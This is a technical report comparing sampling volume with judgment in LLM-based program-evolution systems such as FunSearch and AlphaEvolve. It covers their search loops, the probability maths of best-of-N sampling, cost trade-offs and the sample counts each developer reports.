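# Sampling volume versus judgment in AI discovery systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

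## How FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and similar systems work

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for new results in mathematics and computer science by writing and testing large numbers of programs. A large language model, which is a neural network trained on text and code, writes the programs. An ordinary program called the evaluator then runs and scores each one. The system shows the model some of the better programs, asks for an improvement, and repeats the process. Researchers call this method code evolution. DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and other groups have since built similar open-source systems, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers (InfoQ, 2026).

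A search of this kind can succeed because it tries so many programs that a good one eventually turns up, or because it chooses well which programs to try. How much each contributes matters to anyone deciding whether to spend money on more computers, a better model or a more careful statement of the problem.

In this report, a sample, or candidate, is one program, proof attempt or idea that a language model produces for evaluation. A run is one complete search, from its starting program to its stopping point. Volume is the number of candidates generated and evaluated over all runs, including runs that found nothing. Judgment is the quality of the choices about what to propose, which candidates to build on and which to evaluate.

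### One cycle of the loop

One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size, but they may not overlap or stick out of the square. A computer can check an arrangement in a moment. Finding a good one is hard because the problem has many local optima, as Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) note in *ShinkaEvolve*. A local optimum is an arrangement that no small adjustment improves, although a quite different arrangement would beat it. The best published sum was 2.634 until AlphaEvolve reached 2.635.

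Google Cloud's introductory tutorial for AlphaEvolve uses this problem. The user supplies a starting program, called the seed, and an evaluator. The seed puts one circle in the centre, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in a wider ring, then grows each circle until it touches an edge or a neighbour. The packing is poor, partly because the wider ring does not fit in the square. The code pulls those sixteen circles back to within 0.01 of an edge, where no radius can exceed 0.01. The 26th circle is also never given a position and ends up in a corner. The model may rewrite only the packing code, which is enclosed by markers in the file. The evaluator is outside the markers, so no candidate can change how it is scored.

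Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, write one cycle as six lines of pseudocode, which come down to five steps.

The cycle begins with a draw from a database of programs that already have scores. The system picks one parent for the model to change and a few other programs for it to take ideas from. Chance decides the draw, with the odds tilted towards high scores. ShinkaEvolve has a particularly simple version of the tilt. It ranks the programs by score, with $r_i = 1$ for the best, and picks program $i$ with probability

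$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ every program has the same chance of being chosen. With three programs and $\alpha = 1$, the chances are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. At very large $\alpha$ the system always takes the best program, which is hill-climbing and tends to end on a local optimum. Another ShinkaEvolve rule multiplies a term that rises with the program's score, measured against the median, by $1/(1+N_i)$, where $N_i$ is the number of children the program already has. A parent with nine children keeps a tenth of its weight, so the search shifts toward programs with fewer children.

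Next, the system builds a prompt containing the parent, its score, the other programs with their scores, and instructions. People can also add hints. For example, the circle-packing prompt in *Helix* (2026), a system that combines evolution with reinforcement learning, includes the hints that circles in dense regions often follow hexagonal patterns and that the best arrangements often need circles of different sizes. It also gives AlphaEvolve's result, 2.635.

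The model then writes a change, usually as a set of edits, each containing a few lines of the parent program and their replacement. It may rewrite a very short program in full. In the tutorial, a fast Gemini model (weight 0.7) and a stronger one (weight 0.3) share this work.

The evaluator then runs the new program and checks the 26 circles. A valid packing scores the sum of its radii. If circles overlap or leave the square, the score is minus infinity, and the evaluator attaches a short explanation that goes into later prompts. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, while ShinkaEvolve's allows $10^{-7}$ and OpenEvolve's $10^{-6}$, so a packing that passes one check can fail another until someone shrinks its circles slightly.

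Finally, the system stores the program with its score and the evaluator's comments in what Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* calls the "selection pool", and the program can then become a parent itself. The tutorial stops after ten candidates, which is enough to show the cycle repeating. Research runs last far longer, with many cycles in progress at once.

Without the database and the step that draws from it, these systems reduce to independent sampling, or best-of-N, which sends the model the same prompt N times and keeps the best answer. This is the natural baseline for testing any claim that the evolutionary part helps.

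### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known results concern a different problem, which is to find the largest cap set in each dimension. The points come from an $n$-dimensional grid, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and addition wraps around, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a set of these points in which no three lie on a line, or equivalently no three add up to zero in every coordinate. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. No cap set can contain all of (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), because they lie on a line. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to dimension six.

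In dimension eight the grid has 6,561 points, and *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) puts the size of the search space at around $3^{1600}$. Trying every set is hopeless because the possibilities soon outnumber the atoms in the universe (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023, *FunSearch*).

FunSearch searches among programs that build cap sets. Its developers wrote a fixed skeleton that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns priorities, and the first version gives every point the same priority. Each prompt shows two earlier versions of this function, labelled v0 and v1 in order of score, followed by the header of an empty v2 for the model to complete. In dimension eight, the search produced a function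 that builds a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

The method relies on a guess that good mathematical objects tend to have short descriptions. If they do, a few lines of code can represent a huge set of points, and a search over short programs skips most of the disorderly sets that a point-by-point search would have to consider.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch changes a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can change an entire file, up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, and one candidate may change several parts of an algorithm at once. FunSearch's prompts contain little more than earlier solutions, whereas AlphaEvolve's can include equations, research papers, written instructions and detailed results from earlier evaluations. FunSearch optimises one score, while AlphaEvolve can optimise several.

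The two systems also use different kinds of model. For FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose Codey, a fast model, over a slower and better one, and found that the exact choice made little difference. AlphaEvolve launched with two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many candidates quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. Novikov and colleagues report that it performs better with better models. FunSearch needs an evaluator that finishes within about 20 minutes on a single processor. AlphaEvolve can spend on the order of 100 compute-hours evaluating one candidate because, according to its developers, it needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions.

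### Islands, evaluation cascades and search mode

A search that keeps building on its best programs risks filling up with near-copies of one idea. FunSearch guards against this with islands, which are separate populations that all start from the same seed program. Each prompt draws its programs from one island, and the new programs go back to that island. Every four hours, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to running several small experiments instead of one large one and ending those that get stuck.

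Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that score identically on every test input, so that a hundred versions of one idea count as a single option. It picks a group with probability proportional to $\exp(s/T)$, where $s$ is the group's score and $T$ is a "temperature", and then favours shorter programs within the group. A low temperature makes it pick mostly from the best groups. The temperature falls as the island fills and jumps back up at regular intervals, so the search alternates between refining the best programs and exploring others. AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each of many kinds. In ShinkaEvolve, programs can occasionally move between islands, but the best program on each island stays there.

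An evaluation cascade reduces the computation spent on scoring. The user orders the tests from easy to hard, and a candidate advances to the next stage only if it does well enough in the earlier ones. For example, if the task is to improve a program that solves 30 competition problems with the help of a language model, the evaluator can run each candidate on the first eight problems and drop those that do badly. A cascade doesn't help with circle packing, where one quick check determines the score, so the only way to save computation is to skip the evaluation altogether. ShinkaEvolve skips it for near-duplicates. It compares a new program's code with the existing programs on the island, and if the similarity passes a threshold such as 0.95, it asks a language model whether the new program differs in any way that matters.

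In search mode, each candidate is itself a search program with a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that calling a language model takes vastly more computation than checking one graph or one packing, which gives brute force an advantage wherever checking takes little computation. The model therefore writes programs that carry out the brute-force search. For circle packing, a program would receive the best arrangement so far, shift and resize circles for 100 seconds, and return the best packing it found. That packing's score becomes the program's score.

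Because every program starts from the current best object, the kind of program that scores well changes during a run. Broad, rough searches score best early, while programs that make small improvements to a nearly finished object score best later. The final object often comes from a chain of such programs, none of which has to work well when started from scratch.

### Three counts that go by the name of volume

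Reports on these systems give different figures for how much was tried. The figure may be the number of model calls, the number of samples, which can be larger because FunSearch draws several from each prompt, or the number of evaluator runs. In search mode there is also the number of objects tested inside those runs, which can be far larger than the others. Georgiev and colleagues describe a single model call leading to a search through millions of constructions.

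Suppose a model writes 1,000 search programs for the circle problem. A duplicate check throws out 200, and the other 800 each run for 100 seconds and try a million packings. The three counts are 1,000 samples, 800 evaluator runs and 800 million packings, and the evaluator has used about 22 hours of processor time. If volume means candidates generated and evaluated, it leaves out the 800 million packings.

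A low sample count can therefore still involve a great deal of computation. Better judgment probably explains some of the fall from FunSearch's millions of samples to AlphaEvolve's thousands. But AlphaEvolve's evaluators can also do far more work per candidate, and in search mode much of the trial and error has moved inside them. Georgiev and colleagues point out that with a fixed time limit, the evaluators' total processor time grows in direct proportion to the number of model calls, so it can be calculated from the time limit and the sample count.

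### Four places where judgment enters

Judgment can enter through how people formulate the problem, what the model proposes, which programs the search builds on, and how much evaluation each candidate gets.

People formulate the problem before the first model call. In the circle problem, a program would normally have to get 78 numbers right, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a version in which the program proposes only the 26 centres. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that a computer solves exactly, then finds the best radii for those centres. Someone who knows this can remove a third of the numbers from the search with almost no extra computation. Similarly, on a problem related to cap sets, the FunSearch team read a successful program, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted the next search to symmetric objects, which let them reach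 much higher dimensions.

The evaluator is part of the formulation too. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another, a score that varied smoothly with the distances worked better and faster than counting the touching pairs, presumably because it rewards near misses. A careless evaluator does damage because the search will exploit whatever the scoring code fails to measure. InfoQ gives the example of fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests do not catch. In Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer supplies the evaluator. Gains from a good formulation are easy to credit to the search algorithm. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) warns that, without tightly controlled comparisons, an apparent improvement may come from something else, such as domain knowledge.

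FunSearch's developers thought their model used little context about the problem and described it as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". On that account, most of the judgment comes from the evaluator and the selection rule, and a weak model is good enough if it is cheap to run. AlphaEvolve is based on a more ambitious view of the model, in which it draws on earlier attempts and the comments on them to propose new ones.

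Rules like the ones above choose which programs to build on. These rules are written in advance by people and based mostly on scores, so they cannot identify a program that scores badly now but contains the idea that a later record will need. Islands and the bonus for programs with few children are indirect ways of keeping such programs in use.

How much evaluation each candidate gets matters most when evaluations take a lot of time or compute. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a central decision of the search, because a program that never gets a score can never become a parent. Most systems use a fixed rule, such as a cascade, to make this decision. EvoAlloc instead uses a language model that follows a written strategy and revises it as results come in. Any such filter can discard a good program without the mistake being noticed, since the program never gets a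 score that would reveal it. EvoAlloc therefore gives each rejected candidate a 30 percent chance of a full evaluation.

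## How many extra tries a better proposal is worth

A better model or choice of parent program raises the chance that the next candidate succeeds, while a bigger budget allows more candidates. Within limits, one can replace the other, and we can use probability theory to calculate how many extra tries would bring the same result as the better proposal. That number depends on whether the target is pass/fail or a score. The calculation is simplest when the tries are independent, as they are in best-of-N sampling.

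### Pass/fail targets

A proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it, and a program either builds a cap set of 512 points or fails to. Let $p$ be the chance that one candidate succeeds. It fails with probability $1-p$, so $N$ independent candidates all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent tries all fail is $(1-p)^N$. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives $N = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so $N$ is about $3/p$. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs about 3,000 tries, and a model that succeeds once in 100 needs about 300. Making each proposal ten times as likely to succeed therefore helps about as much as running ten times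 as many tries. The same ratio holds at other confidence levels, since an even chance takes about $0.7/p$ tries and a 99 percent chance takes about $4.6/p$.

The formula also gives an upper bound on $p$ when every try has failed. After $N$ failures, $p$ is probably below $3/N$, but the failures don't show how far below.

### Graded scores

If the scores in a problem such as circle packing follow a normal distribution, the chance that one draw lands more than $x$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. The best of $N$ draws lies near the point that only one draw in $N$ exceeds, where $e^{-x^2/2} \approx 1/N$, so $x \approx \sqrt{2 \ln N}$. The best score therefore rises very slowly as $N$ grows. The web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ as an upper bound that is badly off for small samples.

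*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer approximation. For $N$ up to 100 million, the best of $N$ draws averages about $(0.2069 \ln \ln N + 0.942)^4$ standard deviations above the mean. The table lists values from this formula and the number of draws a model would need to match them if its average proposal were one standard deviation worse.

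| Candidates drawn | Best draw, in standard deviations above the mean | Candidates needed by a model one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 110 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 51,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 950,000 |
| 100,000 | 4.39 | 17 million |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | over 100 million |

A shift in the mean score raises the best score by the same amount. Going from 1,000 candidates to 1,000,000 raises the best score by about 1.6 standard deviations, so a model whose average proposal is 1.6 standard deviations better is worth a thousand times as many tries. The same improvement is worth more extra tries in a larger search. One standard deviation is worth 11 times as many tries in a search of 10 candidates and about 50 times as many in a search of 1,000. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a theoretical paper on best-of-N, gives a general formula for this. If $\sigma$ is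 the standard deviation and $a_N$ is the score that one draw in $N$ exceeds, a search needs about $e^{a_N/\sigma^2}$ times as many draws for its best score to be one unit higher.

The gain from sampling is also proportional to the standard deviation of a model's scores. If an erratic model's average score is one standard deviation below a steady model's, but its scores vary 1.5 times as much, the steady model will typically produce the better best score over a handful of tries. The erratic model overtakes it after about 30. This supports FunSearch's reliance on a model that produces varied programs with little compute, since a model that is better in a single try can be the worse choice over millions of samples.

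### Other distributions and imperfect evaluators

Real scores need not follow a bell curve. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) builds on a classical theorem that the best of many draws behaves in one of three ways, depending on the upper tail of the distribution. The normal distribution has a light tail. Under a heavy tail, such as that of a Pareto distribution, extreme scores are far more common, so extra tries help much more than they do under a bell curve. If the chance of beating $x$ falls as $x^{-3}$, a thousand times as many tries multiply the best score by ten. When scores have a ceiling, as in circle packing, the best score approaches that ceiling and the gains from extra tries shrink towards zero.

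Program scores may also fall into clusters. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, ran small open models on three geometry problems and concluded from case studies that each problem probably has one high-scoring family of algorithms, which the model proposes more often on some problems than on others. Such a search is closer to one with a pass/fail target, where $p$ is the chance that a candidate belongs to the high-scoring family.

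So far we have assumed that the evaluator makes no mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) explains that when an evaluator sometimes accepts wrong answers, success levels off at the share of accepted answers that are right, however many samples the model draws. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 tries, and the evaluator accepts every right answer and one in every 1,000 wrong answers. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, and a million more tries would not change that share. With the same evaluator, a model that is right once in 100 tries would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to about 91 percent.

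More tries can make the result worse. Yano and colleagues study the case where right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more in score. The top score usually belongs to a right answer when there are few samples, but as the number of samples grows, the wider spread of wrong answers makes one of them more likely to score highest, and the chance of picking a right answer falls towards zero.

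### Problems of unequal difficulty

The success formula describes one problem with one value of $p$. Using the average $p$ for a set of problems with different success rates gives an answer that is too optimistic. Suppose a model solves one problem in 19.9 percent of tries and another in 0.1 percent, for an average of 10 percent. With that average, the formula gives a 96 percent chance of success after 30 tries. The true average over the two problems is 51 percent, because the model still has only about a 3 percent chance of solving the harder one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula with an average $p$ gives an upper bound whenever success rates differ.

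The best-known measurements of this effect come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from models that are now old. Their measure was coverage, the share of problems that at least one answer solves. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02 percent with one try to 7.1 percent with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the coverage $c$ after $k$ tries roughly followed

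$$-\ln c \approx A\,k^{-\beta},$$

where $A$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. When $c$ is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of $k$. This is a puzzle, because the success formula says that the chance of failing on any single problem shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved it. Using Brown's data on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem does fall exponentially. The average falls slowly because a few problems have tiny success rates and dominate what remains unsolved. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after $k$ tries is

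$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is a power law. In general, they proved that the exponent $\beta$ appears when the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{\beta-1}$, and, under mild conditions, only then. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had reached a power law another way, from a statistical model of memorization. Schaeffer's explanation has the advantage that one can check it against the success rates of individual problems, and it also accounts for a model that departed from the power law because it had no very hard cases left.

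Small trials are a poor basis for predicting results at large budgets. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the pattern over a few attempts (low $k$) can reflect a term that shrinks quickly, leaving a slower decline that is visible only at high $k$. They got better forecasts by estimating the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

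For a single open problem, nobody knows beforehand the chance $p$ that a try will succeed, and the same mathematics applies to that uncertainty. If the probability that $p$ is below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^\beta$, then after $k$ failures the chance that another $k$ tries will succeed is about $1 - 2^{-\beta}$. That is 50 percent for $\beta = 1$ and 19 percent for $\beta = 0.3$. If those tries also fail, doubling the total again gives the same chance of success but takes twice as many additional tries.

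If a better model multiplies every small success rate $p$ by the same number $r$, it needs about $1/r$ as many tries, because its chance of failing $k$ times in a row, $(1-rp)^k$, is close to $(1-p)^{rk}$. Brown and colleagues saw a similar pattern within a family of models, whose coverage curves had similar shapes but were shifted sideways when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tries. But the Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 tries, so we can't estimate from that result how many of their tries would match one success by a better model.

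### Feedback between tries

Independence is a reasonable assumption for plain sampling, and Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem. Code evolution violates this assumption by design because it builds on earlier candidates, so Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their forecasts.

Feedback can make a search need far fewer tries. If a record requires three separate improvements, and a candidate finds each with probability 1/100, independent sampling has to find all three at once. The probability of that is 1/1,000,000, so it takes a million tries on average. If each improvement raises the score and the search keeps it, the average is 100 tries per improvement, or 300 in all. This advantage depends on the score reflecting partial progress. If the first two improvements leave the score unchanged, the evolutionary search has no basis for keeping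 them.

The authors of *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* report a gap in this direction.

The 2026 paper describes LIMEN, a system that evolves the observations and rewards a learning agent receives. On two grid-world tasks, 30 independent proposals averaged success rates of 2.1 and 0.8 percent, while the best evolved designs reached 97 and 76 percent. Comparing an average with a best result favors evolution, but even the best of the 30 fell far short. By the $3/N$ rule, 30 failures show only that plain sampling probably matches the evolved designs less than once in ten tries, so a match might have taken a hundred samples or a million.

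Feedback can also make tries less useful, when a run gets stuck on one poor idea. Xing and colleagues ran the same search ten times, with 512 successive improvement steps in each run. On circle packing, the runs reliably reached high scores. When the task was to place 11 points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible, several runs got stuck at low scores. The independent unit is then the whole run, so the success formula applies with the hit rate of runs in place of $p$. At FunSearch's reported rate of 4 runs in 140, a 95 percent chance of at least one success would take about 104 runs.

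### When the more expensive model costs less

Once each try has a price, choosing between more tries and better proposals is a spending decision. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the expected cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by its success rate, and includes extra charges in the cost of the attempt. For discovery systems, the main extra charge is for running the evaluator.

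Let a cheap model cost $a$ per call and a strong model $b$, and let each evaluation cost $e$. If the strong model needs $n$ candidates and the cheap one needs $r$ times as many, the totals are $n(b+e)$ and $rn(a+e)$. The strong model is cheaper when $b + e < r(a+e)$, and solving for $e$ gives

$$e > \frac{b - ra}{r-1}.$$

The number $n$ drops out, so the target's difficulty affects the rule only if it affects $r$. If $b$ is less than $ra$, the strong model is cheaper even if evaluation is free.

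Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per call, a strong one costs 30 cents, and the cheap one needs ten times as many candidates, 10,000 instead of 1,000. The two then cost the same in total when each evaluation costs $(0.30 - 0.10)/9$, or about 2.2 cents.

| Cost of one evaluation (invented) | Total with the cheap model | Total with the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $110 | $301 |
| $0.022 | $320 | $322 |
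| $0.10 | $1,100 | $400 |
| $1.00 | $10,100 | $1,300 |

When each evaluation costs a tenth of a cent, the cheap model costs about a third as much in total as the strong one. When each evaluation costs a dollar, the strong model costs about an eighth as much in total as the cheap one, even though its calls are 30 times as expensive. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, also an invented price, the two models cost the same in total when an evaluation takes about 33 minutes on one core.

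Leaving out $e$ can change which option looks cheaper. Brown and colleagues had a DeepSeek model make five attempts at each of a set of real software bugs, at 0.72 cents per attempt. It fixed 29.6 percent of them, while a single attempt by GPT-4o, at 13 cents, fixed 24 percent. The five attempts cost less than a third as much, but those prices cover only the models. By the rule above, if testing one attempt had cost more than about 2.4 cents, the five attempts would have been more expensive, though they would still have fixed more bugs.

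None of the four quantities is fixed in practice. The table of normal draws implies that $r$ grows as the target gets harder, which favours the strong model in long searches. An evaluation cascade favours the cheap model, because many of its extra candidates are bad and cost less than $e$ to reject. The price of a call changes with the length of the prompt and the answer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the logs of 600 runs, one proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the units of text for which providers charge. The values of $a$ and $b$ therefore have to come from the search's own logs, because a price list gives only the cost of a token.

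## Sample counts and evaluator costs in the developers' reports

Few developers publish such logs. Most publish their best score and the number of candidates in the run that reached it, and some omit the count. FunSearch's developers disclosed the most about the resources a run uses, so this section starts with their figures.

### FunSearch's two million programs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch used about two million programs to find I(15,10), an admissible set of 3,003 strings, each 15 digits long. An admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s from which mathematicians build cap sets in high dimensions. A larger admissible set gives a better lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension.

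FunSearch's developers also estimated the resources needed to generate and score that many programs again. Fifteen copies of StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, would each run on one A100 graphics processor, and five servers would each run 32 evaluators. The job would take two days, cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud and use 250 to 500 kWh of electricity, about 0.5 percent of the energy used to train StarCoder.

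This setup implies an average evaluation time. There are 5 × 32 = 160 evaluators, and in 48 hours they supply 7,680 evaluator-hours. Spread over the two million programs, that comes to

$$\frac{7{,}680 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s}}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 14\ \text{s}$$

per program, or somewhat less if the evaluators were sometimes idle. The GPUs supply 720 hours, about 1.3 seconds per program. The whole cost per program, model and evaluator together, is between 0.04 and 0.07 cents.

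The estimate gives the price of generating two million programs, whether or not they include a discovery. StarCoder did not find the full set in any of five runs. Codey, the model that FunSearch normally used, found it in two of five, so a success would take 2.5 runs on average. That average is uncertain, because two successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 5 and 85 percent.

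The 512-point cap set in dimension eight was much harder. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, or one in 35, and the true rate is probably between 1 and 7 percent. If each run used as many programs and cost as much as the admissible-set run, each success took about 70 million programs and $28,000 to $49,000. That assumption may be well off because the two searches have different evaluators, but the factor of 35 does not depend on it. If the team had published only one of its four successful runs, the apparent cost would have been one thirty-fifth of the real cost.

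Easier targets had higher hit rates, so a hit rate depends on the target as well as the system. Three of five runs found the full set for a smaller case, I(12,7), and all 15 of the admissible-set runs that the team counted improved on the previous lower bound. FunSearch also wrote rules for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. The rules from all ten runs beat the two standard rules, using on average 0.44 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum, against 4.20 and 3.90 percent for the standard rules.

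The team also tried CP-SAT, a conventional solver, on the admissible sets. They split each problem into 1,024 parts by fixing ten yes-or-no variables in every possible way, and ran the solver on each part for at least 50 hours. That is over 51,000 solver-hours per problem, nearly seven times the evaluator-hours in the FunSearch estimate. The solver still failed on I(12,7), even with constraints that mathematicians had written by hand to narrow the search, while FunSearch solved it without them.

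### AlphaEvolve's thousands

The best-known figure for AlphaEvolve comes from a table comparing it with FunSearch, in which Novikov and colleagues write that FunSearch used millions of samples and that for AlphaEvolve "thousands of LLM samples suffice". The table describes typical behaviour and does not name a problem on which both systems ran. The body of the paper does not give total candidates, runs, dollars or compute-hours for any of the discoveries. The plots of the experiments in which the team removed parts of the system show effort as a percentage of a compute budget, but do not give the size of the budget.

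The reports give one exact number for AlphaEvolve's improvement of a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices: the improved version took 15 mutations. They changed the optimiser, the starting values, the loss function (the quantity that the program tries to minimise) and the range of settings to try. The 15 mutations are the successive changes that led to the final program, so the number leaves out all the candidates that led nowhere and doesn't measure how much searching was necessary. If the run evaluated between 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, the 15 make up between 1.5 and 0.15 percent of them.

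In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, called the drop from millions of samples to thousands "a remarkable and unexpected improvement" and wanted a deep understanding of how it happened. Davis regarded most of the other differences between the two systems as ordinary progress between generations of a program. AlphaEvolve has stronger models, fuller prompts and more thorough evaluators than FunSearch, and it worked on different problems, so the comparison in the white paper cannot show how much each of these contributed to the drop.

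Evaluation alone could use a lot of compute. If a run evaluated 1,000 candidates at 100 compute-hours each, the order of magnitude that AlphaEvolve's developers mention, it would use 100,000 compute-hours. That is 13 times the evaluator time in the FunSearch estimate, for one two-thousandth as many programs. This total is illustrative, and DeepMind has not reported one. An evaluation cascade would reduce it, and the developers describe 100 hours as feasible, which may be far more than they usually used. The hours may also be on accelerators such as GPUs, which cost many times as much as ordinary processor cores.

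AlphaEvolve's "thousands" of samples could have taken much less computation than FunSearch used, or much more. In search mode, each candidate had a time limit of, for example, 1,000 seconds. At that limit, 1,000 candidates on one core each take about 280 core-hours, less than 4 percent of FunSearch's 7,680. The two systems use the same evaluator time if each of the 1,000 candidates gets about 7.7 core-hours, and AlphaEvolve uses more if they run longer.

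### Fewer calls to the model

ShinkaEvolve has the smallest headline sample count. Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI report that it found a record packing of 26 circles after 150 samples. They used 75 generations to design an agent for competition mathematics and 30 to produce a new loss function for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to only some of their parts.

They credit three methods for the low counts: the rule for choosing parents, the novelty check for near-copies, and a rule that decides which language model writes the next candidate. The last is a bandit rule, which sends more calls to the models whose earlier proposals did well but still tries the others occasionally.

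The novelty check saves evaluations but not model calls, because the model has already written the program when the check rejects it. A search with many rejections can therefore make more calls than evaluations, so a count of "samples" is clear only if the developers say which they mean. The bandit rule saves calls but needs several models to choose from. ShinkaEvolve's included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, both strong commercial models at the time. On circle packing, evaluation was probably a small expense. *ThetaEvolve* reports that ShinkaEvolve's final program takes about 75 seconds to find its packing, and 150 programs that each ran that long would need only about three hours in total.

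*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls to the language model in a different way. The model writes a program with adjustable parts and lists several options for each, so a program with three such parts and three options for each stands for 27 programs. An ordinary search algorithm then tries combinations without using a language model. It credits each option with the best score of any program that used it, favours options with high scores, and stops when the best score has not improved for a set number of rounds. The system then discards the options that appear in none of the top programs, and the reduced program becomes a possible parent.

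With a budget of 20,000 calls per run, X-evolve found a 512-point cap set in three of five runs. Zhai and colleagues estimate that those calls cost about $18 per run, at the prices of a cheap hosted model and assuming 2,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per call. That is about $30 in model calls per success. Chance can hardly explain the gap between 3 in 5 and FunSearch's 4 in 140, since even with so few runs X-evolve's true rate is probably above 15 percent. However, the prompt hinted that the score depends on relationships between a coordinate and its mirror image or neighbours. This gave X-evolve some of the information about useful symmetries that FunSearch's developers had to discover by reading FunSearch's programs.

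The $18 also leaves out evaluation, where most of the trial and error now happens. Zhai and colleagues counted evaluations on a related problem, finding large sets of points in a graph with no two connected (independent sets). The search took about 260,000 evaluations to reach its best average result when it tested programs in batches of 8, and about 1.4 million in batches of 64. Both versions were limited to 10,000 calls, so the larger batches meant at least 137 evaluations per call. X-evolve needed about a hundredth as many calls as FunSearch, but its evaluation count on this problem was within a factor of ten of FunSearch's two million. Zhai and colleagues warn that evaluation may become the new bottleneck.

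### Training the model during the search

The systems described so far keep the model fixed throughout a run. A newer group trains it during the search using reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write programs like its better-scoring ones. This training uses large batches, so these systems need many more candidates than ShinkaEvolve.

Xing and colleagues say that ThetaEvolve uses 204,800 candidates in a run, compared with about 150 calls for ShinkaEvolve. The 204,800 figure comes from a speed test in which ThetaEvolve generated that many candidates in 5.4 hours on four GPUs, while OpenEvolve took 63.6 hours. The test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that did not come near the circle-packing record in any reported run. ThetaEvolve's speed comes from handling requests in batches. If at most 16 evaluations ran at once, which is the setting *ThetaEvolve* gives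 for its experiments, each took at most about 1.5 seconds on average.

The record packing came from a model with 8 billion parameters, which produced 512 programs per step. A run lasted 65 steps (33,280 programs) with training and 100 steps (51,200 programs) without it. Both versions beat AlphaEvolve's packing. Each was run three times, with the mean and best score published, for a total of about 100,000 programs with training and 154,000 without. A single run with training produced about 220 times as many programs as a single ShinkaEvolve run. Based on the speed test, the ratio would be almost 1,400.

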